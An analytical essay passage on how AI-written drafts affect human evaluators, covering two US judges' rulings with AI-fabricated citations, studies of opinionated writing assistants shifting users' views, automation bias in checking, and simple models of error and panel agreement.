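In Wingate's case, teachers, students, parents and organisations had sued over a state law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. On July 20, Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, which briefly blocks a law until the court can hear more. Arrington (2026) reports in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* that the order listed 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and two defendants whom nobody had sued. It also quoted phrases that were not in the law and cited declarations by four people who, the appeals court later wrote, "may not even exist".

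On July 22, lawyers for the state told the court what was wrong with the order. The court then removed it from public view and replaced it with a corrected version still dated July 20. The state asked for an explanation and for both versions to be on the record, but Wingate, who called the errors "clerical", refused. ABA Journal quotes his reply in its headline, *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*.

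Neals's case was a dispute between investors and a drug company, CorMedix. In a letter to Neals, Senator Grassley (2025), who chaired the Judiciary Committee, listed the problems the company's lawyers had found in the June 30 ruling. The ruling attributed two statements to the defendants that were not in the cited sources, attributed quotations to decisions that did not contain them, and reported that other courts had refused to dismiss cases they had in fact dismissed. Neals withdrew the ruling the day after the lawyers wrote about the problems, and issued a new one in August.

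Grassley's October questions to both judges produced the fullest account of what had happened. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together information from the case file. Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the rules of both the judge's office and the law school. The office's ban was unwritten. Both judges wrote that their drafts normally went through several rounds of review, including citation checks, and that an early draft had reached the public record by mistake without any of this review.

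If that is right, the check that failed was the one that should have stopped anyone from publishing an unreviewed draft. In a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the legal ethicist Bruce Green wondered whether it was "just an incredible coincidence" that two judges had accidentally released drafts and both drafts had misused AI. A less flattering explanation is that judges' offices publish unchecked drafts more often than they admit, and outsiders notice only when a draft contains invented quotations.

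A skipped review does not explain the corrected order in Mississippi either. The court knew the first version was full of errors when it issued the corrected one, which still cited a nonexistent case, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, notes that journalists had questioned that citation in July 2025. Wingate refused to explain on August 1.

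Neither judge told Grassley that the AI was to blame. Neals called the release "human error", and Wingate called it "a lapse in human oversight". But both wrote that they had taken action over the conduct of the clerk or intern "that resulted in the mistake". This is close to a moral crumple zone. The intern had apparently broken a rule and deserves some of the blame, but neither the intern nor the clerk designed the judge's system for reviewing and publishing decisions. If a bad draft could become a court order without the judge reading it, the fault lay mainly in arrangements the judge was responsible for.

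Wingate accepted part of this, writing that "it is my job to ensure the veracity of all cases cited". A second clerk in Wingate's office now reviews every draft before the judge sees it, and staff attach a printed copy of each cited case. Neals put the ban on AI in writing and strengthened his office's review process. Both gave their reasons to a senator through the office that administers the federal courts, more than two months after the parties first raised the errors.

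Wingate replaced the restraining order with a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting block on the law, and Mississippi appealed. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit cancelled the injunction and gave the case to another judge, condemning Wingate's "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications". AI was not the only reason, since the majority also thought Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent. The court imposed no penalty on him. The teachers and students who had sued arguably lost the most, because the state could enforce the law against their schools again while the case continued.

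Courts treat lawyers differently. In February 2026 the same appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 for filing a largely AI-written brief without verifying it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer to Pay $2,500 in Sanctions Over AI-Written Brief* (2026). Judge Jerry Smith sat on that panel and later wrote the opinion about Wingate. People generally cannot sue American judges for damages over their rulings, because judges should not have to fear the losing side. A judge can therefore be answerable and to blame without being liable. A New York bill would change this a little by making judges who use AI recklessly in their decisions subject to discipline, according to Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026).

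### What the evaluator owes the person evaluated

The parties in both cases could at least expect that the judge had read the ruling and the material it relied on. Another legal ethicist, Stephen Gillers, said in the same press report that "the judge has to read the case which they cite", whether it came from AI or from a clerk. A student might prefer an accurate mark from a machine to an inaccurate one from a teacher who read every word. The student may also want to know why the essay got that mark, and a teacher who has not read it can only pass on what the machine wrote.

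The person evaluated is also owed the reasons that actually produced the verdict. This became an issue at the Mississippi appeal hearing. *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban* (Vance and Bose, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyer, Rob McDuff, admitted the errors were serious but added that "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the restraining order. On this view, the judge made the decision and the AI only supplied faulty support for it. Wingate had made a similar point to Grassley, explaining that "clerical" meant a failure to confirm facts, not an error in the core legal reasoning.

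That defence is weaker because the facts mattered to the order. A court that grants such an order normally has to find that the plaintiffs would otherwise suffer serious harm, and this one described harm at three universities without any evidence of it. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that one of the appeal judges asked whether the panel could be confident that the invented citations had not swayed the decision. Either they did sway it, and the decision relied on invented material, or the order did not give Judge Wingate's actual reasons. In the second case, the state could have refuted every false claim without addressing what had persuaded the judge.

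Confidentiality is a separate duty, and an evaluator can breach it without giving up any judgement. One of the dropouts might have written on her leaving form that she was ill. She told the programme, and may have agreed to let an evaluator read the form, but she did not agree to share it with a software company. If Ruth quoted the form in her report and pasted the text into a public chatbot for polishing, she would break that confidence even though she did all the thinking herself. Grassley asked both judges whether anyone had entered non-public information into an AI tool. Wingate answered that the clerk had not, and Neals that the intern had no access to such information. Restricting access is the better safeguard because it does not depend on an intern's discretion.

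Finally, people need a way to contest the verdict. They need a copy of it, and someone with the power to change the decision must look at the evidence again. Having the LLM that wrote the draft answer the complaint would not be enough. In Mississippi, the state argued that all parties were entitled to "a complete and accurate record" for the appeal, States Newsroom reported. Wingate refused to put the original order back, reasoning that people might cite a flawed ruling by mistake, but a clear label could have prevented that. The appeals judges could read the original only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion, and they wrote that they were "lucky" to have it.

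Disclosing that an LLM was involved also helps, because people then know to look for invented quotations as well as ordinary mistakes. The federal courts' interim guidance of July 2025 suggests only that users of AI consider whether to disclose it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. In both cases the losing side's lawyers caught the errors, and they had the case files, a strong motive and clients to pay for the hours. A student who gets back a mark and two paragraphs of comments has far fewer resources for finding errors.

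## How a draft changes the verdict

The plaintiffs' lawyer in the Mississippi case argued that AI had supplied bad support for Judge Wingate's order but had not made the decision. That defence assumes a person can use a draft without letting it affect their verdict. Sometimes people can, but a draft can also sway a careful evaluator's verdict without their noticing, even when every sentence in it is true.

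Suppose Ines receives the original draft on the training programme, with its 62% against 55%, and reads the word "effective" before opening any of the records. Anchoring is the psychological term for the pull of a figure or opinion seen first. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) note in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* that it is strongest when the first option is plausible. Ines would probably go straight to the records if the draft made a less plausible claim, such as that the programme was a fraud.

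The draft also affects what Ines thinks about. Because it discusses employment rates, she wonders whether the 62% is right and whether seven points is a big difference, but she never considers the 60 dropouts. Agreeing with the draft is easier than disagreeing, because replacing "effective" with "the records do not show whether the programme was effective" means rewriting the summary and the recommendations as well. And she never has to write a sentence beginning "Of the 200 people who enrolled", which would have made her find out what happened to all of them.

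*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) recorded much of this in people writing a short post about whether social media is good for society. The researchers set up an AI assistant to argue for one side and suggest a continuation whenever a writer paused for about two seconds. Immediately afterwards, they replayed the session to each of 19 writers and asked what they had been thinking. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits, but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Another found it easier to decide whether to agree with a sentence than to come up with one. Two said that after a few good suggestions they had started accepting new ones without reading to the end. Writers who disliked a suggestion sometimes wrote a rebuttal to it, so the suggestion still determined their topic.

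Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs from 1,291 sessions of an earlier, similar experiment. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had nearly four times the odds of writing about it. For a topic with a 20% chance of appearing without a suggestion, that would mean a chance of about 50% with one. The odds were still 1.65 times as high when the researchers counted only words that people had typed themselves. These figures are correlations, and they probably overstate the effect, because the AI was continuing each person's own text. Someone who was already moving towards the topic of loneliness would have received more suggestions about it.

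### Experiments with opinionated assistants

The logs came from an experiment that does show cause and effect. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people the same question about social media and gave each person an assistant that favoured social media, one that criticised it, or no assistant. The assistants ran on GPT-3, which is now several generations old. People who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good for society, although participants wrote an average of 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text.

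The participants' own opinions also shifted, but by less. In a survey after the task, 45% of the people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Haste explains part of the effect on the writing, but people who took their time were still affected. On a scale from −1 to 1, the assistants shifted the opinions expressed in posts by 0.38 when the posts took under 160 seconds to write, and by 0.20 when they took four to six minutes. Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who agreed with it thought the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced, as did 30% of those who disagreed.

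Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for people's opinions before the task, but a later team led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, which included some of the same researchers, did. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the team's two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in all. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools with an assistant that favoured it, and ended up nearly half a point closer to its view on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. In the second, the researchers asked people weeks in advance for their opinions on the death penalty, felons' voting rights, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's, while the control group's did not change.

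About 30% of the participants in the first experiment accepted none of the suggested text, yet their opinions shifted too. The researchers warned some people before the task that the AI was biased and told others afterwards, but neither group's opinions shifted any less. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

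The people in all of these experiments were giving opinions on public questions, not evaluating anything. They had no records to consult and nobody to answer to, and the researchers had biased the assistants on purpose. An examiner with a script and a rubric has much more to check a bad suggestion against. But the suggestions in Williams-Ceci's first experiment were about 24 words long and arrived while people were already writing, whereas a full draft gives the evaluator the whole argument before they start writing. The experiments do not show which of these differences matters more. They also do not show whether the new opinions lasted, because the surveys came soon after the writing.

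### Writing as a way of thinking

If reviewers often work out what they think only while drafting, an evaluator who skips the writing skips some of the judging.

Psychologists' models of writing give this idea some support. Bhat and colleagues summarise Flower and Hayes's model, in which writers come up with ideas, put them into language, get the words onto the page and assess the result. Writers find the ideas by searching their memory with the topic and the reader in mind. An evaluator who starts from an AI draft can go straight to assessing it. Bhat and colleagues describe this as a move from asking "What do I think about this?" to asking "Do I agree with this suggestion?"

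Their timings fit this description. On average, people took 31% of their text from the AI but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on their screens for around 110 seconds. The researchers estimated that the same suggestions would have appeared for 72 seconds during the natural pauses of people who wrote alone, so people probably spent at least 37 of about 250 seconds reading and assessing them. Bhat and colleagues also cite a study by Kosmyna and others, who found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people writing with an LLM. That is poor evidence about judgement, because a calculator presumably also reduces brain activity while improving the answers.

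The most convincing evidence comes from a third group in Williams-Ceci's first experiment, who read the AI's arguments as a list before writing without suggestions. According to Dolan, their opinions moved less than those of people who saw the arguments while writing. Williams-Ceci mentions several possible explanations for the larger effect of writing with the AI. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or more easily recall the arguments they have just used. The experiments were not designed to test which explanation is correct.

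Writing changed these people's minds in the direction the researchers had chosen, which should also worry anyone who thinks that writing improves judgement. By the same process, a reviewer who opens with a harsh paragraph may talk themselves into rejecting a paper, even without AI.

Evaluators also do some of their thinking before they write. Ruth noticed the dropouts while reading the enrolment list, and a radiologist usually sees the fracture before dictating a word. Reading a draft can also start a thought. One of Bhat's participants said that misinformation would never have come up without the AI. Writing probably matters most when the evaluator must weigh many considerations against one another, as in programme evaluation or peer review, and least when the evaluator applies a detailed rubric to a short answer. None of these studies measured how many doubts people would have had if they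 had done the writing themselves, so we can only guess how many a draft prevents.

### How much weight does the draft get?

A simple formula helps to keep track of what a draft does to a score:

final score = (1 − w) × own score + w × draft score

The evaluator's own score is the one they would have given without the draft, and w is the weight they give the draft, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they copy it. For example, if a reviewer would have given a paper 3 out of 10, the draft's score is 6, and w is 0.4, the final score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 6, or 4.2.

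The formula is only an illustration. Nobody has shown that evaluators average scores in this way, and an evaluator who reads the draft first may never form a score of their own. But it shows why the same draft can be harmless for one paper and decisive for another. If the conference rejects every paper scoring 5 or below, the paper above is rejected with either a 3 or a 4.2. If a reviewer would have given a paper 4.5 and gives the same draft the same weight, the score rises to 5.1 and the paper is accepted.

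To measure w, researchers need to know what people would have said without the AI, which is also a reason for evaluators to record a verdict before they open the draft. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment that did this. Participants looked at 12 faces and said whether they were mostly sad or mostly happy. They then saw the answer of an AI, which the researchers had made biased, and could change their own. They almost never did when the AI agreed with them, but when it disagreed they switched 32.7% of the time. Each answer could only be sad or happy, so w here is an average over all the disagreements, about 0.33. The participants had already given an answer, so the weight might well be greater when the AI's opinion comes first.

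People have followed AI much further in hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) simulated AI hiring recommendations with varying degrees of racial bias. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), each of the 528 participants saw a job description and five candidates: two white men, two Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and one unqualified candidate included to disguise the study's purpose. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that people chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no AI or a neutral one. They followed the recommendations of a moderately biased AI, and when the AI was severely biased, they picked the candidates it recommended about 90% of the time.

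Several candidates were suitable, so people had little reason to overrule the AI, and the experiment probably shows how much weight a recommendation gets when the choice is close. That is still a serious problem, because employers most need a person's judgement in close choices. In a survey that Wilson cites, 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they rejected nobody without human review.

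Teachers in another study, *Human or AI?* (2025), were less deferential. They looked at ten pieces of student work, each with unlabelled scores from an AI, a teaching assistant and a hybrid of the two, and chose the score they agreed with most. More teachers preferred the teaching assistant's score in six cases and the AI's in four, and the hybrid never came first. But choosing between rival scores is easier than noticing that the only score on the page is wrong, so the study does not show what these teachers would have done with the AI's score alone.

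Giving a draft some weight can be reasonable, since a second opinion often improves on a first. But people seem to be bad at telling how much weight they have given it. Most of Williams-Ceci's participants denied that the assistant had influenced them at all.

### Which way the drafts pull

A draft doesn't change the verdict if it matches the one the evaluator would have reached alone, however much weight the evaluator gives it. Several studies compare LLMs' verdicts with people's. They show in which direction a draft's verdict would differ from an evaluator's, but not whether it would sway the evaluator, because they measure only the models.

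In peer review, models have mostly rated weak papers too highly. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences. Its ratings were close to the human ones for good papers but too high for papers that people had rated low, even though the researchers told it to examine weaknesses as carefully as strengths and gave it an example of a paper at each score. Its reviews also put more emphasis than the human ones on empirical rigour and technical implementation, and less on novelty and clarity of presentation. A reviewer working from such a draft may therefore spend little time on whether the paper contributes anything new.

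Reviewers who choose the score themselves and ask an LLM for the reasons have a related problem. Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, asked three LLMs to review 98 published works in health research, with and without a suggested score. The models matched the suggested score only 32% of the time, but it still influenced them. When the suggestion corrected a score that had been too low, the review usually became more positive. The models were much worse at finding the reasons for a low score. In reviews that started out too generous, the models covered less than a quarter of the weaknesses human experts had raised, even when the suggestion brought the score down to the right level. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

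In exam marking, AI is not consistently stricter or more generous than human graders. Olivos, Kamelski and Ascui-Gac (2025), in *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course*, found that two GPT models generally marked more generously than the human graders when given no model answers. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) reports that the AI was slightly strict, with totals on most handwritten exams between about two marks below the human total and just under one mark above it. The AI and human totals had a correlation of 0.97, but small differences can still change a borderline result. If the pass mark is 40, and an examiner would have given 41 where the AI gives 39, the student fails as soon as the AI's total gets more than half the weight. The same paper recommends that a person review every grade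 before it becomes official, which protects borderline students only if the reviewer is not drawn to the AI's total.

### What happens in real peer review

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) examines whether LLMs change actual scores, using more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from the large machine-learning conferences ICML, NeurIPS and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The researchers used a statistical method to estimate from the words in each text how much of it an LLM had written, and counted anything above 15% as LLM-assisted. By this measure, more than a quarter of the reviews at the latest ICLR they studied were LLM-assisted.

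At ICLR, which publishes reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones, LLM-assisted reviews gave higher scores than other reviews. On a scale from 1 to 10, the difference was 0.25 points for human-written papers and 0.63 points for LLM-assisted papers, which looked like favouritism towards LLM-assisted papers. When Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, using 10,945 papers that had received both kinds, the differences were 0.24 and 0.34, and the gap between them could easily have been chance. LLM-assisted reviews gave weak papers in general higher scores, by 0.4 to 0.5 points where another human reviewer had given a 3 or less, but hardly raised the scores of good papers. LLM-assisted papers therefore benefited more because more of them were weak.

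Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers but not between reviewers. Reviewers who are short of time or new to the subject may be more likely to use an LLM and also less willing to give a harsh score, so they might have been just as lenient without it. The method also detects only wording, so it can't distinguish reviewers who took the verdict from an LLM from those who only had their prose polished. The scores are the final ones, which some reviewers had changed after seeing the authors' replies and the other reviews.

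Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o review some of the papers alone. It gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7, whatever its quality. On the human-written ICLR papers, its scores were 1.62 points above the human ones, while those of the real LLM-assisted reviews were only 0.24 points above. The formula then gives a w of about 0.15. This estimate is rough, because the two figures come from different samples and many of the reviewers had probably never seen an LLM's score. The result would also be the same if 15% of the reviewers had copied the LLM's score and the rest had ignored it, which might worry a conference much more.

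The decisions of senior researchers are harder to explain by a draft's influence. At ICLR, area chairs read the reviews, write a summary and recommend whether to accept the paper. When an LLM had helped with the summary, the odds of acceptance were about 24% higher than for papers with similar reviews. But when GPT-4o handled the whole task for 230 papers, it accepted only 19% of them, compared with an actual acceptance rate of 47%. If drafts like that had influenced the area chairs, their decisions should have become harsher. Sharma and colleagues suggest that area chairs may use LLMs mainly for acceptances, which are easier to write, or that lenient area chairs may use them more. Something similar could explain part of the leniency toward weak papers. Other results are also mixed. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of ICLR in which scores in AI-assisted reviews were about 0.14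 points higher than in human reviews of the same paper, while Kim and colleagues found a near-zero effect on scores at ICML in 2026.

### Several judges, one draft

Important verdicts often come from a panel, partly because one judge's mistakes tend to cancel out another's. They cancel less well if the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose n judges are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. The variance of the panel's average score, a measure of how far it tends to miss, is then (1 + (n − 1)r) / n times that of a single judge. For independent judges it would be 1 divided by their number. Setting the two equal shows how many independent judges the panel is worth:

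n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Judges who read the same paper will always share some errors. If the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.2, three judges are worth 2.1 independent ones. If a shared draft raises r to 0.6, they are worth only 1.4. Two judges who never saw the draft would be worth 1.7, so the conference would have done better with two reviewers and no draft than with three who shared one.

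The weighting formula shows how this could happen without anyone noticing. Suppose each of the three judges gives a weight of 0.4 to the same draft, and the draft's errors are unrelated to theirs but typically twice as large. The draft then adds exactly as much error to each judgement as the lower weight on the judge's own opinion removes, so the judges would seem as accurate as before if tested one at a time. But the correlation between their errors has risen from 0.2 to 0.71, and their average is now only as accurate as that of 1.2 independent judges. If the draft's errors were no larger than a judge's, the panel's average would be more accurate than before, because the draft would in effect be a fourth opinion.

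Schroeder and colleagues tested how much shared suggestions increase agreement between people. They asked 410 online workers to label quotations from community conversations, many of them about health and vaccination, using a fixed list of themes. Five people labelled each quotation. Of the labels that GPT-4 suggested, all five people chose 8% when they worked without the suggestions and 38% when the suggestions were already highlighted on the screen. A majority of the five chose 40% without the suggestions and 81% to 87% with them. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. The suggestions saved no time, but people who had them felt more confident.

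The judges were not experts, and specialists might resist GPT-4's suggestions more. Still, the agreement between judges would probably have misled anyone running such a project, because agreement is usually taken as a sign of reliability. The unaided majority applied one label, for people who said they based their decisions on data, to four quotations, while people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions applied it to 19. A health department reading the second set of results would have a very different idea of why people get vaccinated.

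At a conference, each reviewer would normally produce their own draft, perhaps with a different LLM, which should make the errors less alike, though maybe not by as much as one would hope. On a scale of agreement from 0 to 1, labels from GPT-4 and Llama, a rival model, scored 0.62 against each other, but 0.47 and 0.44 respectively against those of the unaided majority. Panels made up entirely of LLMs have the same weakness, judging by the title of a paper that Preiss and Yang cite, *Nine judges, two effective votes* (Kohli, 2026).

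## Why errors in a draft get past the person checking it

Even careful and experienced people miss errors when they check AI drafts, which weakens the usual reassurance that a person checks a draft before it counts. Errors also get through when the check is skipped. Judge Wingate's and Judge Neals's offices both had such checks, and both judges said the faulty rulings had been issued without them.

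One reason is that checking an evaluation is a different task from making one. An evaluator judging the training programme starts with the records and works out what they show overall, while someone checking a draft usually starts with its sentences and asks whether each is true.

### Wrong statements and missing ones

If the draft had put the employment rate at 72%, Ines could have caught the error in a minute. She would know from the sentence what to look up, and the records show 87 out of 140, which is 62%. She could check every figure in the draft this way, and she would know when she had finished.

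This method can't find the 60 dropouts, because no sentence in the draft mentions them. Ines also can't simply list everything the draft leaves out. If each of the 200 records has ten entries, there are 2,000 facts it could include, and a two-page report has room for perhaps 30. Nearly all the omissions are therefore correct. To see that the dropouts are one of the few that matter, Ines has to judge what would change the verdict, which is the task she had handed to the LLM. Checking for omissions therefore takes much the same judgement as writing the evaluation.

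AI-written clinical notes contain both invented content and omissions. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on software that records and transcribes a consultation, then has an LLM write the notes for the clinician to approve. It reports invented content in 1.47% of note sentences and omissions affecting 3.45% of transcript sentences. The inventions were more often serious, since 44% of them could have changed a diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. Multiplying these rates gives a serious invention in 0.65% of note sentences and a serious omission in 0.58% of transcript sentences. A transcript is normally longer than the notes, so a typical consultation probably produces at least as many serious omissions as serious inventions.

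One transcription tool recorded an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day as at least ten minutes. An orthodontist rereading the notes would probably notice that error. If the tool had left the instruction out, the notes would still have read normally. Different products agreed on only 35.8% of their statements about the same consultation, and a clinician who sees one product's notes can't tell what another would have included. But O'Kane and colleagues also found that clinicians writing their own notes leave out more than the AI does.

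An omission can mislead even people who have all the evidence in front of them. Taib, Partridge and colleagues, in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eye movements of ten NHS breast screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, as they read 60 mammograms with and without an AI system's marks. According to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, the AI failed to flag a cancer in 14 cases and gave false-positive results in another 14. In the cases where the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% when they worked alone to 39% with the AI's help. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that in these cases the readers' eyes settled less often and for less time.

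The readers seem to have treated the lack of a mark as an all-clear. Relying on the marks can be useful when they are right. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) describes an earlier eye-tracking study in which AI support improved cancer detection and helped radiologists focus more on suspicious areas. That presumably leaves less attention for the rest of the image. Taib's study was small, and its test set contained far more AI errors than would occur in a screening clinic. But the readers at least had the cancers in view, whereas an evaluator who reads only the draft cannot notice the dropouts.

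### Smooth text and rare errors

The problem of checking a machine's work arose long before LLMs. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes it for people who supervise automated chemical plants and aircraft. A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it is working. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" if the controller makes decisions faster than a person can and takes more into account, because the operator can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

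Bainbridge also cited vigilance experiments, which had found that even highly motivated people can keep watching a display where very little happens for only about half an hour. An alarm helps, but somebody has to notice when it is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". An evaluator could likewise tick off a draft's figures one at a time without taking them in.

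Reading a report is more engaging than watching a dial, and the evaluator can stop and go back, so the half-hour limit probably doesn't apply. But Bainbridge also argued that operators stop monitoring effectively when a system has worked acceptably for a long time, and this applies to evaluators too. Suppose Ines still receives 12 drafts a day, and 2% contain a serious error. She will receive one of these about every four working days. If she catches one in five, she will find an error about once a month. After three weeks of finding nothing, she might reasonably start to read a little faster.

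The way LLMs write makes this worse. Bainbridge warned that an automatic controller can "camouflage" a fault by compensating for it until it is too late to fix, and recommended building systems that fail obviously. LLMs often fail without any outward sign. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that LLMs can state invented facts as fluently and confidently as true ones, and argues that people confuse polish with reliability. It is a position paper, not an experiment, but the confusion is easy to understand, because polish in human writing is some evidence of care. A junior colleague who hadn't understood the enrolment figures would probably write a muddled paragraph about them, and Ines would see where to look. An LLM can write a clear paragraph about the 62% without taking the dropouts into account.

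People are much better at catching errors that look like errors. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words often make nonsense of a sentence, which may be why reviewers caught so many. The errors were also so frequent that reviewers would have expected to find some.

### What the check removes

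Some simple arithmetic shows how much a check contributes. Suppose a share e of the drafts contain a serious error, and the checker catches and corrects a share d of those. The share of signed reports that still contain an error is then:

e × (1 − d)

The table compares an LLM that often makes mistakes with a better one whose mistakes the checker rarely catches.

| | Errors in 1,000 drafts (e) | Share caught (d) | Errors caught | Errors left |
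|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker LLM | 100 (10%) | 60% | 60 | 40 (4%) |
| Better LLM | 20 (2%) | 20% | 4 | 16 (1.6%) |

With the better LLM, 1.6% of checked reports contain errors, down from 4%. But the checker now lowers the error rate by only 0.4 percentage points, compared with 6 before. Without the check, the rate would be 2%, so the low error rate now comes almost entirely from the LLM.

A better LLM can also make the final reports worse if people relax their checking while the drafts still need it. If the LLM halves the error rate to 5% but the checker relaxes and d falls to 15%, errors remain in 4.25% of the reports, slightly more than the original 4%. This can't happen once the LLM's own error rate is below 4%, because the reports would then be better than before even if nobody checked them.

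The checker's detection rate can fall even if she remains just as attentive. Suppose Ines catches every wrong statement but no omissions. If the weaker LLM's 100 errors are 60 wrong statements and 40 omissions, she catches 60% of them. If the better LLM makes four wrong statements and 16 omissions, she catches only 20% of its errors, because a smaller share of them are wrong statements.

Ines also can't work out from her own experience what share of the errors she catches. She finds four errors in 1,000 drafts, but she would have found the same number if the LLM had made only four and she had caught them all. To find out whether the LLM makes few errors or she misses many, someone would have to check a sample of the reports she passed against the records.

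*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a case in which users could not see how badly a system was performing. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted software meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated the software independently. When researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays, they found that the software had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors and nurses saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not add up the failures.

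A company's promise that "a human reviews every report" is little evidence that its AI system is safe unless the company also gives e and d. The check may also be weakest when people need it most. Suppose that, after months of good drafts, the better LLM starts drafting reports on an unfamiliar kind of programme and its error rate goes back up to 10%. If Ines still catches only 20% of the errors, 8% of the reports will be wrong, twice as many as with the weaker LLM and a watchful checker. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, notes that recent studies cast doubt on the idea that a person and an AI tool will catch each other's mistakes.

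A check that lowers the error rate by only 0.4 percentage points may still be worth having. If those four errors in a thousand are missed cancers, most patients would want someone to look for them. The formula also leaves out the correct drafts that checkers sometimes change into wrong ones.

### What a full check costs

Ines could catch many more errors by reading all the records before she looked at the draft. Suppose that takes her two hours, and writing a report herself would take another hour. If she reads the records and then spends 15 minutes comparing an AI draft with what she found, she saves 45 minutes. If she only looks up the draft's figures, which takes half an hour, she saves two and a half hours. So 70% of the larger saving comes from not reading all the records, and an employer who expects that saving is in effect asking her to skip them.

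The work of checking can even outweigh the help a computer gives. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which people and machines together performed worse with computer assistance, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

The effort of checking depends on what the machine produces. A radiologist can inspect a mark on a mammogram in seconds, but Sánchez suggests that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This might explain a puzzling result from a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without, a difference that could easily have been chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with GPT-4 had access to better answers but perhaps could not tell when to accept them. The trial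 did not measure the reason, and Goh and colleagues suggest other explanations, such as poor prompting. In a draft evaluation, checking the 62% figure takes a minute, but checking whether the word "effective" is justified could take all afternoon.

Many American clinics now have an LLM draft replies to patients' messages for a doctor or nurse to edit and send. Checking these drafts takes real effort. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises 23 studies, most of which used GPT-4 or older models. In one study, an LLM drafted replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients, and about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. A doctor using that system would have had to stop about one draft in 14 from reaching a patient.

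The doctors and nurses in these early trials don't seem to have accepted the drafts without checking them. In three American pilots, they used 12% to 20% of the drafts, and in one of these they sent only 2.6% with little or no editing. In another study, of 10,679 replies, doctors with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying. In the examples, they kept the LLM's pleasantries and rewrote the substance. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that nearly all drafts needed editing and that time savings were inconsistent. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI drafts for patient portal replies* describes a 2026 analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, which concluded that drafts could sometimes add to the editing work.

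This is some evidence that people check carefully when drafts are visibly poor. It doesn't show how many dangerous replies went out, because a doctor can edit one part of a draft and still miss a wrong instruction in another. As the drafts improve, doctors will presumably edit them less, and a clinic that counts only edits won't know whether the drafts contain fewer errors or the doctors are missing a larger share of them.

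### Who resists a wrong suggestion

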